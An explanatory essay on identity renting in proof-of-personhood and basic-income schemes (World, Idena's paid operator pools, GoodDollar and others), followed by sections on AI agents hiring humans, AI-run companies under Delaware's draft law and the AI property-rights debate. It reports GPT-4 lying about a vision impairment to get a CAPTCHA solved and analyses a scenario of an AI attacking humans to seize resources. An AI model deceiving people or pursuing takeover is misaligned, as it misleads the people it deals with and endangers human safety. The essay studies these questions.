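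### Paid to be scanned

World itself was the main buyer of iris scans in most countries. Crowds formed in Nairobi in launch week in 2023, and the Kenyan government suspended the scans within days. After the project relaunched in Brazil in late 2024, news outlets described people from poor parts of São Paulo travelling to be scanned for tokens worth several hundred reais, partly paid in instalments over the following year. Many came for the money and knew little about the scan's purpose.

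Brazilians often called getting scanned for the token grant selling one's iris. The grant came from the project, and people who kept their phones kept control of their accounts, so they weren't renting out their identities. But paying for scans attracts people who have no other use for a World ID. They have little to lose by handing it to a middleman, especially if he offers cash today in place of a year's instalments. The instalments also give him a reason to keep the account working.

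Regulators have mostly worried about privacy and consent. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority ordered the company to stop paying for scans, on the grounds that a person who needs the money can't consent freely. It rejected the company's appeal in March and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais for violations. Kenya's High Court reached a similar conclusion in May 2025 and ordered the deletion of Kenyans' biometric data. Spain's regulator imposed a temporary ban in March 2024, and Hong Kong's ordered a stop to the scans in May 2024. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* lists nine places that had investigated the project or banned some part of it.

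Banning payment probably reduces resale, since it removes both the many indifferent recruits and the tokens a buyer would want. Deleting iris codes could increase resale. If a company erases someone's code but leaves the World ID active, that person can be scanned again as a new user and get a second ID to sell. A privacy regulator protects the person who was scanned, and may have no reason to care whether the register still counts each person only once.

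World has meanwhile expanded elsewhere, opening six shops in the United States in 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025). Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 World released a tool for proving that a Zoom participant is a human and not a deepfake, and that it offers to put Orbs in clients' offices. Some of the first financial firms to try the tool, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. If employers adopt the tool, a World ID could become worth far more than a $50 grant to anyone who wants to hold a remote job under another person's name. The tool might not stop the Americans already paid to appear on camera for North Korean programmers, since they are real people and could be scanned too.

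## Basic-income experiments and the people paid to verify

Nobody tracked what happened to World IDs after their sale, but Idena's public records cover several years of repeated checks. Idena launched in August 2019, aiming to pay every verified person equally. Ohlhaver and colleagues traced its accounts up to May 2022 and found that 23 operators controlled almost half of the rewards.

### Six puzzles in two minutes

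Every one to three weeks, everyone on Idena took the test at the same moment, with two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025), a study of whether AI can solve these puzzles, gives an example in which someone takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. Participants made the puzzles themselves, starting from random pairs of words. A newcomer needed an invitation, and could reach full "human" status after passing four sessions in a row.

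The system relied on this timing, rather than a passport or an iris scan, to stop people from registering twice. Ohlhaver and colleagues thought that a few people were quick enough to keep up two accounts, and very rarely three, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

Half of the rewards came from these sessions and half from running a node, a program that stays online and helps process the blockchain's transactions. Idena paid both in its own token, and its *Validated identities* describes the rewards as "a form of universal basic income". According to *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, they came to about $50 to $60 a month in 2020. From January 2020 to May 2022, an account's total reward for the period between two sessions ranged from $1.60 to $98, with a median of $14.

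The stake that discouraged account sales was 20% of everything an account earned, and the owner could withdraw it only by closing the account. If an account had earned $500, a seller who had kept a copy of the private key could close it the day after the sale and take the $100 stake. Older accounts had larger stakes, so their sellers had more to gain by cheating buyers. A buyer also had to find someone to pass the next session, because an account that missed or failed too many sessions lost its status.

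### How operators kept the keys

As the network grew, groups of accounts began sending their unlocked tokens to the same address at the same time, and the tokens went on to exchanges and never came back. Modified versions of Idena's app appeared that hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. The published notes on one version mention removing "dangerous buttons". In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about running a "human pool". The operator had found more than 500 people who would take part in sessions, or find others who would, for payment in local currency.

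The stake offered no protection against this arrangement. Some participants had never seen the key, so they couldn't use it to close the account and take the money. Others had the key but didn't know what it was for.

Idena tried to alert participants by displaying its web address during the puzzles, but the pools kept growing, and it dropped the measure in August 2022. Participants rarely left the pools. In one apparent case, an operator complained in a public chat of theft. The transactions suggested that a participant had obtained the key and left with the stake and the rewards the pool had collected.

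### Cheaper pools and fewer independents

Idena's users doubted they could get rid of hidden pools, so in March 2021 they decided to make them visible. An account could now officially delegate its node to a pool, so participants could let somebody else run the node without giving up their keys. The pool received rewards for each account but had only one vote, however many accounts it contained.

The change also made pools much cheaper to run. Suppose an operator has *a* accounts. Each brings in *c* from the sessions and *m* from the node, and costs *t* for the participant's time. A node costs *n*. The operator's profit changed as follows:

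- before delegation: *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)
- after delegation: *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

The difference is (*a* − 1)*n*, the cost of every node except one. A rented server for a node cost about $7 to $10 a month, according to *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022), a proposal to change Idena's rules. At that price, an operator with 500 accounts would have saved roughly $3,500 to $5,000 a month.

This mattered most when the token was cheap. Suppose each account brings in $2 from a session and $2 from its node, while the participant costs $1 and the node costs $4. An operator with 500 accounts would lose $500 by running a node for each, make $500 by running none, and make $1,496 by sharing one node among them all.

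Delegation also weakened the stake as a defence. The locked 20% was supposed to let a seller cheat a buyer, but an operator could close a delegated account and take that money without the participant's key.

Independent accounts fell from 62% of the network in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022, while accounts in pools of more than 15 grew from 22% to 61%. Most of this shift came from new accounts joining pools. Idena announced 8,283 validated identities in about June 2021, which implies around 5,100 independent accounts. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022, and at the May share about 4,300 of them would have been independent. The number of independent accounts therefore fell by less than a fifth, while the number in the larger pools rose about fivefold.

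| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accounts | 27% | 18% |
| All pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 largest operators | At least about 40% | About 48% |
| The three largest operators | About 19% | About 24% |

The 23 operators made up less than 0.6% of the separate parties on the network. Rewards were meant to be equal, but an account run by one of these operators earned about 1.8 times as much as an independent account. This was probably mainly because the operators kept their nodes running, while many independents did not.

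### What the transactions prove

The blockchain provides strong evidence that one party was operating many people's accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. In each pool, accounts joined or closed simultaneously or one straight after another, which would be unlikely if hundreds of people were acting independently. Closed accounts sent their stakes to the operator. In nearly all the pools, accounts also handed over rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator presumably wasn't yet providing any service. Transfers between pools suggested that some shared an operator, so the 31 pools appeared to have 23 operators.

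Operators paid participants in local currency, so the blockchain has no record of the payments. Two operators, one in Russia and one in Indonesia, confirmed that they paid people, and together they controlled about 14% of all accounts. For the pools that controlled another 26%, the researchers had only circumstantial evidence. They noted that large pools had grown quickly and that the known ones were in countries with cheap labour and weak courts. They also argued that if these pools had been honest services for looking after keys, someone would have advertised them and a few customers would have complained.

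This silence is weak evidence. The researchers didn't search the community's chat channels systematically. Someone who solved puzzles for cash might not have known about the channels, and satisfied customers would have had no reason to complain.

The 40% estimate of accounts under someone else's control is still more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out another 84 pools of more than 15 accounts, which held 21.5% of the network, and any operator who never used delegation. But it doesn't measure how many people were involved. In Ford's model, one hired helper maintains several identities, and the transactions don't show whether Idena's operators used helpers this way.

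Two of the study's three authors had a financial interest in Idena. Mikhail Nikulin is a founder, and both he and Paula Berman held its token. Puja Ohlhaver held none and received no payment for the work. The main finding is embarrassing for Idena, and anyone can check the transactions, so the conflict of interest probably didn't inflate the 40%. It is more of a concern for the study's two claims in Idena's favour, that bots had failed to get past the puzzles and that the stake had discouraged people from selling accounts. The study provides much less evidence for these.

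### What half an hour of puzzles was worth

According to the study, operators could have made 2 to 55 times a participant's normal wage, but this range doesn't follow from the study's own data. It puts the hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, and compares these with the lowest reward of $1.60 and the median of $14. In some places it assumes that each session took a participant 30 minutes, but it uses 15 minutes in the calculation.

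The table shows what an operator would have kept from each hour of a participant's work after paying the local wage.

| Time per session | Lowest reward, Russian wage | Median reward, Indonesian wage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $4.22, or 1.9 times the wage | $55.28, or 77 times the wage |
| 30 minutes | $1.02, or 0.5 times the wage | $27.28, or 38 times the wage |

The study's "55 times" therefore looks like the margin of $55 an hour, mislabelled as a multiple of the wage. The correct range is about 2 to 77 times for 15 minutes of work, or 0.5 to 38 times for 30 minutes.

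Even the corrected figures overstate operators' profits, because they leave out the cost of nodes and recruiters. The tokens could also lose value before an operator sold them. The study's notes also include higher estimates of average earnings: $4.21 an hour in Russia and $1.10 in Indonesia. At that Russian rate, an operator who paid for half an hour of work in the worst period would have lost about 50 cents.

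In a typical period, though, the margin was wide under any of these assumptions. Half an hour of work would have cost between 36 cents and about $2.10, and the account brought in $14. If operators paid only the local wage, participants received between 3% and 15% of the basic income, while Daniel gets 30%. Nobody seems to have published what the operators paid, so the share could be higher or lower.

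### The operators' defence

Operators told the Idena team that they were providing a service to willing people and that some participants had come back after learning how the system worked. The Indonesian operator, who had more than 1,400 paid accounts, argued that the network needed pools in order to grow because many users wanted someone else to deal with the complications.

Some of this is plausible. A person taking part alone had to keep a node online day and night, update the software and find a way to turn an obscure token into money. An account in one of the biggest pools earned about 1.8 times as much as an independent one, so an operator could have kept 40% of the rewards and still left the participant slightly better off. Both sides could have gained, as with the work licence in the rent model.

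The strongest evidence against the defence is that operators kept participants' keys. After March 2021 they could run a node for someone without that person's key, but the largest pools still showed signs of shared keys. A participant might have wanted the operator to keep a key, because a lost key can't be reset like a password. But most people would want some way to hold the operator to account before giving it access to everything in their wallet, and the researchers found no sign that participants had one.

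Some of the people solving puzzles may not have been able to consent. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the children were paid or whether they thought it was a game. That operator had only 91 accounts in May 2022, so the case hardly affects the totals.

### Rewarding savings instead of people

By May 2022 many independent users feared that Idena would collapse. Operators were selling their tokens almost immediately, which put pressure on the price. But pools of more than 15 accounts had only 2.4% of the votes and independents had 89%, because each pool counted once. A rule change, *IIP-3*, also made accounts wait to vote after leaving a pool. Otherwise an operator could have released hundreds of accounts shortly before a decision and voted with all of them.

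The independents used their majority to change what Idena paid for. The locked stake had earned nothing until *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) let people add their own tokens to it and earn a return on the stake. An account's share of the staking rewards depended on its stake raised to the power of 0.9, so larger stakes earned more in total but less per token. *IIP-5* then applied the same formula to the rewards for running a node.

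This greatly reduced the return on controlling extra people, whom an operator still had to pay for each session. Suppose an operator has 100,000 tokens to stake. Splitting them among 100 accounts instead of keeping them in one raises the operator's weight in the formula from about 31,600 to 50,100, or 58%. When Idena paid every account the same, 100 accounts earned 100 times as much as one.

The new formula made renting less attractive, but Idena gave up much of its basic income, because a large part of the rewards is no longer paid equally. In midenaio's example, a stake of 100,000 tokens earns 1,680 tokens per period from staking, while a stake of 100 earns 3.35.

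The projected gains for solo users, who ran their own nodes alone, were just as uneven. midenaio estimated how the new node rewards would have worked in one period in 2022. Solo users' share of the rewards would have risen from 6% to 22%, while the 38 largest pools' share would have fallen from 47% to 32%. But 419 of the 618 solo users had stakes of 500 tokens or less, and their average reward would have fallen from 46 tokens to 44. The three with the largest stakes would have gone from 49 tokens to 3,655 each.

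These were projections, and there is less evidence of what happened afterwards. The number of validated participants fell from its April peak of 15,778 to about 11,000 by July 2022. Two of the three largest operators, including the Indonesian one, later disappeared after further changes to the rewards. One would expect this if the redesign had made it unprofitable to pay people for puzzles. But a falling token price would have had the same effect, and Ohlhaver and colleagues give no later estimate to compare with the 40%. The participant count also doesn't show how many of those who left had been working for operators.

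In November 2022 the largest pool was still earning substantial amounts from invitations and from making puzzles, neither of which required much stake. *IIP-7* (midenaio, 2022) moved more than half of the puzzle-making money into a fund for people who made extra puzzles, divided partly according to their stakes. The large pools had also been weakening the test, because they made puzzles centrally from a few templates, such as a story about someone waking up, and *IIP-7* warned that AI could learn to solve these.

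The redesign also created a new way to make money from temporary identities. Someone invited by a user with a large stake could earn a large reward for joining. Some people passed the required sessions, closed the account to withdraw the reward and then looked for another invitation. *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) locked the reward for ten periods, so that collecting it would take ten sessions instead of three. *IIP-12* acknowledged that the abuse would take more work but would still be possible.

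Idena has since described itself as "puppet-resistant". Its profile on Karma, a website that lists crypto projects, credits the regular tests and the new staking rules but gives no data. A description of Idena on Coindar, a cryptocurrency events site, mentions a minimum stake for voting. If that is correct, voting now requires money as well as personhood. Fewer outside services may be relying on Idena's test. Human Passport's *Idena Stamp (Retired)* records that in January 2026 the company stopped accepting Idena accounts as evidence of personhood.

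### Whether the puzzles still need a person

Operators paid people only because software couldn't solve the puzzles reliably. Plesner and colleagues tested AI models on 11,674 puzzles from Idena's early years. Humans had answered 95.3% of them correctly. The best single model answered 77.9% correctly, and a combination of 15 models 85.2%. Guessing would give about 50%.

Idena requires a score of 75% for "verified" status, and 92% over at least 24 puzzles for "human" status. The best model's average accuracy was high enough for "verified" status, which brings rewards, though it could still have scored too low in a given session. Even the combination of models fell short of the 92% needed for "human" status.

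These results are out of date. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from before 2025, and AI has since become much better at interpreting pictures. The puzzles were also old, and in August 2022 Idena began adding visual noise to its pictures to make them harder for software. The best models of late 2026 can very likely put four pictures in order, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on Idena's current puzzles.

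If software can pass Idena's test, the 500 people in the Russian pool would lose their payments, and the operator could create as many accounts as there were invitations. Idena would face an ordinary Sybil attack, and the timing of the sessions and the two-minute limit would do little to stop it.

### Other basic-income tokens

Ohlhaver and colleagues studied one system closely instead of comparing several, so their 40% figure can't be assumed to hold for other basic-income token projects. Those projects verify people in different ways, which changes what a renter would need from a holder.

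To join the Proof of Humanity register, applicants submit a deposit and a video showing their face and the address of the account they are registering. Someone already on the register has to vouch for them. Over the next several days, any registered person can challenge the application and win the deposit if an online court called Kleros finds that the application broke the rules. Accepted applicants get their deposit back and receive a steady flow of a token called UBI.

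The public video gives strangers a chance, and a financial reason, to catch anyone who tries to register twice. It provides little evidence of who controls the account, because an applicant can hold up an operator's address as easily as their own. The study of Idena cites one relevant case, in which a file of evidence accused a Proof of Humanity profile of "sock puppeteering". The accusation shows that the problem worried users, but one case is not enough to tell how common it was.

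GoodDollar makes a small daily payment to people who pass a face check on their phones. In principle, an operator with access to an account could collect the money each day and call on the holder only when the next face check was due. The work would be divided as it was in Idena's pools, except that the holder would pass face checks instead of solving puzzles. The small payment limits what an operator could offer the holder, but Idena's experience suggests that a few dollars a month can be enough where wages are low.

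Circles and Duniter rely more on people who know each other. In Circles, every member issues a personal currency at the same rate, and others accept it only if they trust that member. An operator who invented a thousand accounts would therefore have currencies that no one wanted. A rented account is more useful to the operator because its owner's friends already trust it. But those friends may notice if the account starts behaving strangely, and they can stop accepting its currency.

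Duniter's members certify people they know, and each member receives a daily payment. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* reports that in 2020 the community valued these payments at roughly $30 a month. As with Circles, an operator would need holders with real friends, and such holders are harder to recruit in bulk than strangers who can solve a puzzle. But the friends' certificates don't show who spends the money.

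### When the payer chooses the recipients

Publicly run basic-income trials leave much less room for identity renting. In Finland, the social insurance agency Kela picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and paid each €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They didn't have to apply and couldn't decline to take part. A city-led trial in Stockton, California, gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years from 2019. In both trials, the organisers knew who the recipients were before they paid anything.

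A renter can't profit by signing up new people for such a trial, because the organisers wouldn't select them. In Stockton, a renter would have had to find one of the 125 recipients in a city of about 300,000. The recipients knew what they were getting and received it with little effort, so, like the informed holder in the rent model, they would have wanted more than a renter could afford. Idena's operators could recruit people who had never heard of the reward, which isn't possible in a trial that notifies and pays its recipients directly.

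A chosen recipient can still lose control of the money. Stockton paid through prepaid debit cards, which a recipient could hand to a partner or lender along with the PIN. The organisers of both trials mainly wanted to learn how the payments affected work, income and well-being, so their headline results don't show how often recipients rented out their identities. The trials were also too small and too short for anyone to build a recruiting business around them. Their results are therefore poor evidence of how well a permanent payment, open to anyone who registered, would resist identity renting.

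In a larger programme, the staff who register people can become the weak point. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, disclosed in 2023 that people including its own staff had stolen about $900,000 from its programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Staff had registered SIM cards for the recipients and kept control of some, so payments for eligible families went to phones those families didn't have. Like Idena's operators, the thieves could collect money that was meant for real people. This was theft rather than renting, because the families hadn't agreed to it.

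## AI agents as renters, and the law on what they may own

The people who hired timber claimants, rented delivery accounts and ran Idena's pools were all human. An AI agent could take their place, either renting identities for a person or company that sets its goals and keeps the proceeds, or acting for itself and spending the proceeds on purposes nobody chose for it. There is a little evidence about agents that work for someone else and almost none about agents that act for themselves.

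In March 2023, OpenAI described a test in which its GPT-4 model persuaded a worker on the gig site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. But researchers had set up the task and operated the website for the model, and the worker sold a minute's work rather than the continuing use of an identity.

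### What researchers found on RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let agents hire people without that kind of help. Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar collected the 303 listings visible on the site on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. The prefix of each poster's account number depends on how the poster connects to the site, which let the researchers count 204 listings from the ordinary website and 99 (32.7%) from channels meant for software.

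A listing can come through a software channel without an AI agent having decided to post it. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings gave 127.0.0.1 as the address where workers should send their results. Every computer uses that address for itself, so the results would never have left the worker's machine. Both details suggest that no human was typing the listings, but a simple script working through a human's list could have produced them. The count of 99 could also be too low, because a program can use the ordinary website too.

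Eight listings sought accounts, at a median of $13 each, and four sought someone to act under another person's identity, at $60 an hour. One listing offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Five more, all from software channels, offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who would register with a crypto or financial service through the poster's link and pass its identity check. These five are the study's closest examples of software paying for a human's verified status. But the poster probably wanted a referral bonus, which requires the human to pass only one check, while a renter needs the human to come back.

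The paper gives conflicting totals for several basic quantities.

| Quantity | One total | Another total |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50,953 | 29,953 |
| Worker places filled | 295 | About 96 (0.8% of 12,049) |
| Abusive listings | 51 | 35 |

The lower figure for applications is probably right, because it equals the sum for the separate channels. The paper describes the 295 as listings that had found at least one worker, but 168 of the 303 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled, so 295 makes sense only as a number of workers. On either count, the listings filled less than 3% of the places they offered. Posters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those recorded no worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing required, sent a screenshot as proof and was never paid.

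YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, had people read 779 listings visible on 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. They found that 241 (30.9%) asked for identity proof, meaning something that identified the individual worker. The share that wanted to rent an identity may be smaller, because the audit doesn't separate identification that was the job itself from identification that proved the job was done. A worker who has to appear in a photo to prove that she visited a shop would presumably count. The audit also covers only what posters requested, and they had already cancelled 404 of the listings. A set of keyword rules correctly picked out only 25 of the 241, so anyone looking for identity deals on such a site would have to read the listings.

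The site labelled 676 of the listings as coming from humans, 72 from agents or bots and 31 from something else. Nobody can check these labels, and in February the site had labelled almost every listing from the software channels as human. Listings with an agent label more often required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75.0% against 55.3%). But they came from only 20 named posters, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data.

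The German newspaper Die Zeit reported that nobody had ever completed a job through RentAHuman. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, attributes this finding to Christopher Helm, a researcher who found the site's internal data unprotected. Helm downloaded the data in February and saw a zero under "Total Bookings" in every profile. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Die Zeit's reporter, Eva Wolfangel, spoke to three people who had said that a bot called Memeothy hired them. All three admitted they had contacted the bot themselves, and the deals had been made through messages on X.

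The claim about completed jobs therefore rests on one column of data from the site's first month, and the site may have failed to record some bookings. But the zero is consistent with Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), whose reporter looked for work for two days that month and earned nothing.

By autumn, some people were getting paid for jobs on RentAHuman. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," though a Hungarian artist had posted the listing. Someone else earned €9 for walking in circles outside Porto's city hall, and the listing didn't explain why. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings came from humans who ran or used agents. Nobody seems to have documented an agent on RentAHuman paying for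 continuing use of a person's verified status, whether for itself or for an operator.

### Authorised agents and rented identities

In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, a toolkit for delegating a verified identity to an AI agent. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, the agent can then prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who that person is.

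AgentKit works with x402, a payment system from Coinbase and Cloudflare. When an agent requests something from a website, the site replies with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. With AgentKit, the site can also ask for proof of the person behind the agent. The site can then limit each person to, say, one free trial, however many agents that person runs.

World later tested such a limit by offering 500 hats, one for each verified human. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Unchained, a crypto news site, reported that the uniqueness check stopped people from getting extra hats by creating extra agents. But the test couldn't establish whose idea each purchase was.

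Like Daniel's fund, the shop can't tell delegation from renting. If a reseller paid Daniel $5 to authorise its agent, that agent would present the same valid proof as a shopping assistant buying a hat for its owner. The shop might notice a reseller that had paid 50 people like Daniel if 50 parcels went to one warehouse, but a fund that sends digital money has no deliveries to check.

Official delegation may make renting easier. Daniel no longer has to hand over a password, and the reseller's agent doesn't have to pretend to be human. Websites that allow agents also lose some of the clues that expose a rented account. An account that stays logged in all night could be used by a North Korean programmer or, just as easily, by an approved shopping assistant. But if Daniel can withdraw his authorisation at any time, the reseller will have to keep paying him to leave it in place.

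According to Unchained, World wants AgentKit to make people accountable for what their agents do. An anonymous proof allows only limited accountability. A site that can count one person's purchases can presumably also block that person's agents, but it can't bill the person. Blocking Daniel's World ID would punish only Daniel, and the reseller could replace him for another $5.

### Companies without people

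An agent can't own what it collects, however it gets access. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that no legal system recognises the agents on RentAHuman as persons. When an agent hires someone, the other party to the contract has to be somebody else, perhaps the developer, the company with the account or the platform.

Software can still control property that it doesn't own. A program with the private key to a crypto wallet can spend the money in it, since the blockchain checks only the key. But because the agent doesn't own the money, it can't sue to get it back if a hacker or the developer takes it.

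A company might narrow this gap, because the law treats it as a person that can own property. In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaced its workers with machines, left its decisions to computers and finally bought back all its own shares. As JURIST retells it, outsiders would hardly have noticed the change.

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a practical version in 2014. In the United States, the owners of a limited liability company (LLC) are called its members, and an operating agreement sets most of its rules. Someone could set up an LLC as its only member, adopt an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resign. The company would still own its property and would still have to follow the program's decisions.

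Its weak point is the resignation, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern answered that some of these laws let the operating agreement override that rule, and that two companies could also own each other. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept a company permanently without members. Scherer's argument seems stronger. The 90 days give a dead owner's heirs time to take over, which would be odd if legislators had been content for a company to have no owner. But no court seems to have decided the question.

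Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted most of Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. LoPucki expected criminals to be among the first to use companies run by software, since nobody can imprison a program. A state ban might achieve little, because founders could register in another state that wanted the fees. The companies would still need banks and suppliers, who might insist on dealing with a responsible human. But the experiments with company formation providers found that many never ask who is behind a company, and a nominee can satisfy some of those who do.

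A much simpler way to have software run a company is to pay a human to be the company's owner and director and sign whatever the software produces. Mossack Fonseca charged $150 a year for a nominee director. The software would have much the same practical control as in Bayern's scheme, and no court would have to consider whether a company can exist without members.

### Delaware's draft and the states that say no

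Delaware, which has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, is considering a draft bill that would let AI agents manage companies openly. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new kind of business called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), an AI agent would direct the AIC, which could buy and sell property and go to court in its own name. Each AIC would need one member, either a human or an organisation.

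The member would have to keep enough money in the company. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* adds that members who didn't, or who used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, would lose their protection from its debts. AICs could operate only in a trial supervised by a committee that includes Delaware's attorney general and the chief justice of its supreme court.

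If an AIC bought a warehouse, it would own the warehouse, and the member would own the AIC. This would suit an agent that works for a firm, because the firm could stop paying a nominee director to pretend to make the decisions. An agent acting for itself would get a manager's powers, but the profits would belong to the member. To keep the profits for its own purposes, the agent would need a member willing to act as a straw owner.

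Outsiders might struggle to detect such a member. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that the draft would exempt from public disclosure many of the records that companies give state regulators. If those records included the evidence of who put up the money and who received the profits, only officials could check whether the member was a real investor.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the main published case for the idea, but both writers have a stake in it. Stan notes that Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would help run the programme, and that the AI company Nay heads is building it. They cite a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that the law in several states doesn't clearly prevent an AI from running a company. If that is right, a supervised trial could be safer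 than leaving people to experiment unsupervised. But this argument for a trial would be weaker if, as Scherer argued, courts are likely to close the gap themselves.

No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of both houses. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

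Other states have moved in the opposite direction. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. The table lists three of these laws and three proposals.

| State | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person | Law since 2023 |
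| Utah | Stops public bodies from recognising AI as a person | Law since 2024 |
| Missouri | Would bar AI from owning property and holding corporate roles | Introduced in 2025, did not pass that session |
| Ohio | Would bar AI from owning property and leading a business | In committee, with no hearing between November 2025 and July 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person | A legislator announced it in September 2026 |

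Ohio's House Bill 469, one of the broadest of these bills, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. The bill will lapse when the legislative session ends this month unless both chambers pass it. The Missouri bill that Fox News describes has similar aims. The Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

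These measures would do little about straw ownership. An AI already can't own a flat in Ohio, and a human who holds one on an agent's instructions would still be the owner on paper. Barring agents from leading businesses would rule out a company like Delaware's AIC, but a human director could still follow a program's advice on every decision. A ban could raise what agents' operators are willing to pay for a compliant human, because it would remove the legal alternatives. To reach straw owners, a state would have to examine who controls and profits from the property, as India does under its benami law and Canada does under its fishing rules.

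### Truth Terminal's money

A chatbot called Truth Terminal is the best-known case of people holding assets for an AI. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, created it and gave it an account on X in 2024. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange of posts. In October a stranger launched a joke cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, based on a subject the bot often posted about. Truth Terminal promoted the currency, and fans sent tokens to a wallet associated with the bot. The currency's total market value briefly exceeded $1 billion, and its tokens in the wallet were worth millions.

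Truth Terminal had no legal right to any of this money. Ayrey controlled access to the wallet and had a say in which posts went out. He has said he wants a nonprofit to look after the bot and its assets until the law lets it own itself. Most donors presumably knew they were giving to a chatbot, so nobody had to hide the arrangement. The arrangement also involved no entitlement reserved for humans, so Ayrey was more like a guardian than someone who rents out an identity.

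A trust would only partly solve the problem of keeping the money for Truth Terminal. An ordinary trust needs a beneficiary who can take a dishonest trustee to court, which a chatbot can't do. Many US states allow a trust for a purpose instead of a person, usually for up to 21 years, with a named human to enforce it. Such a trust could pay for the bot's servers, but the bot still wouldn't own anything.

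The case is also weak evidence about agents that act for themselves. Truth Terminal wrote about wanting money and independence, but Ayrey had trained it partly on conversations he had collected, and a human decided what happened to the wallet. The case shows that an AI can attract assets from strangers who like the idea of giving them to one, but not that it can keep those assets from the person who runs it.

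### Whether an AI should be able to own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm would make humans safer. They argue that humans and a powerful AI with different goals could each have a reason to attack first, and that these rights would give both sides more to gain from peace.

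A simple game with invented numbers shows how this might work. If humans and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets 4, and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose peace also allows trade worth 2 to each side. Each then gets 5 from peace, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. An AI that can't keep what it earns gains nothing from trade, so the argument depends on property rights.

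Trade doesn't remove the danger, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Peace also depends on how strong the AI is. If it could get 6 from a surprise attack, the 5 it gets from peace would no longer be enough. Supporters can reply that an AI that is better than humans at everything might still prefer to buy some human work and concentrate on what it does best. But that work has to be worth more to the AI than the land, energy and other resources it could take from humans, and nobody knows how long that will remain true.

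Hoel and Aguirre oppose almost any rights for AI. They argue that today's systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one wouldn't have the lasting, unified self that personhood requires, partly because it runs as many copies. They also fear that companies made up only of machines would be a step towards AI taking power from humans. They would require every AI system to be registered, controlled by a natural person, and able to have its decisions read by humans in court, so that no one could use AI to avoid liability.

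The disagreement over liability is partly about who would have the money to compensate victims. If an agent owned its earnings, anyone it harmed could seek compensation from them. But a firm could give a risky job to an agent that owned almost nothing, leaving the victim little to collect. Delaware's draft is meant to prevent this by requiring the member to keep enough money in the company. Hoel and Aguirre's proposal would instead keep a human responsible, although a straw owner might take on that role for a fee.

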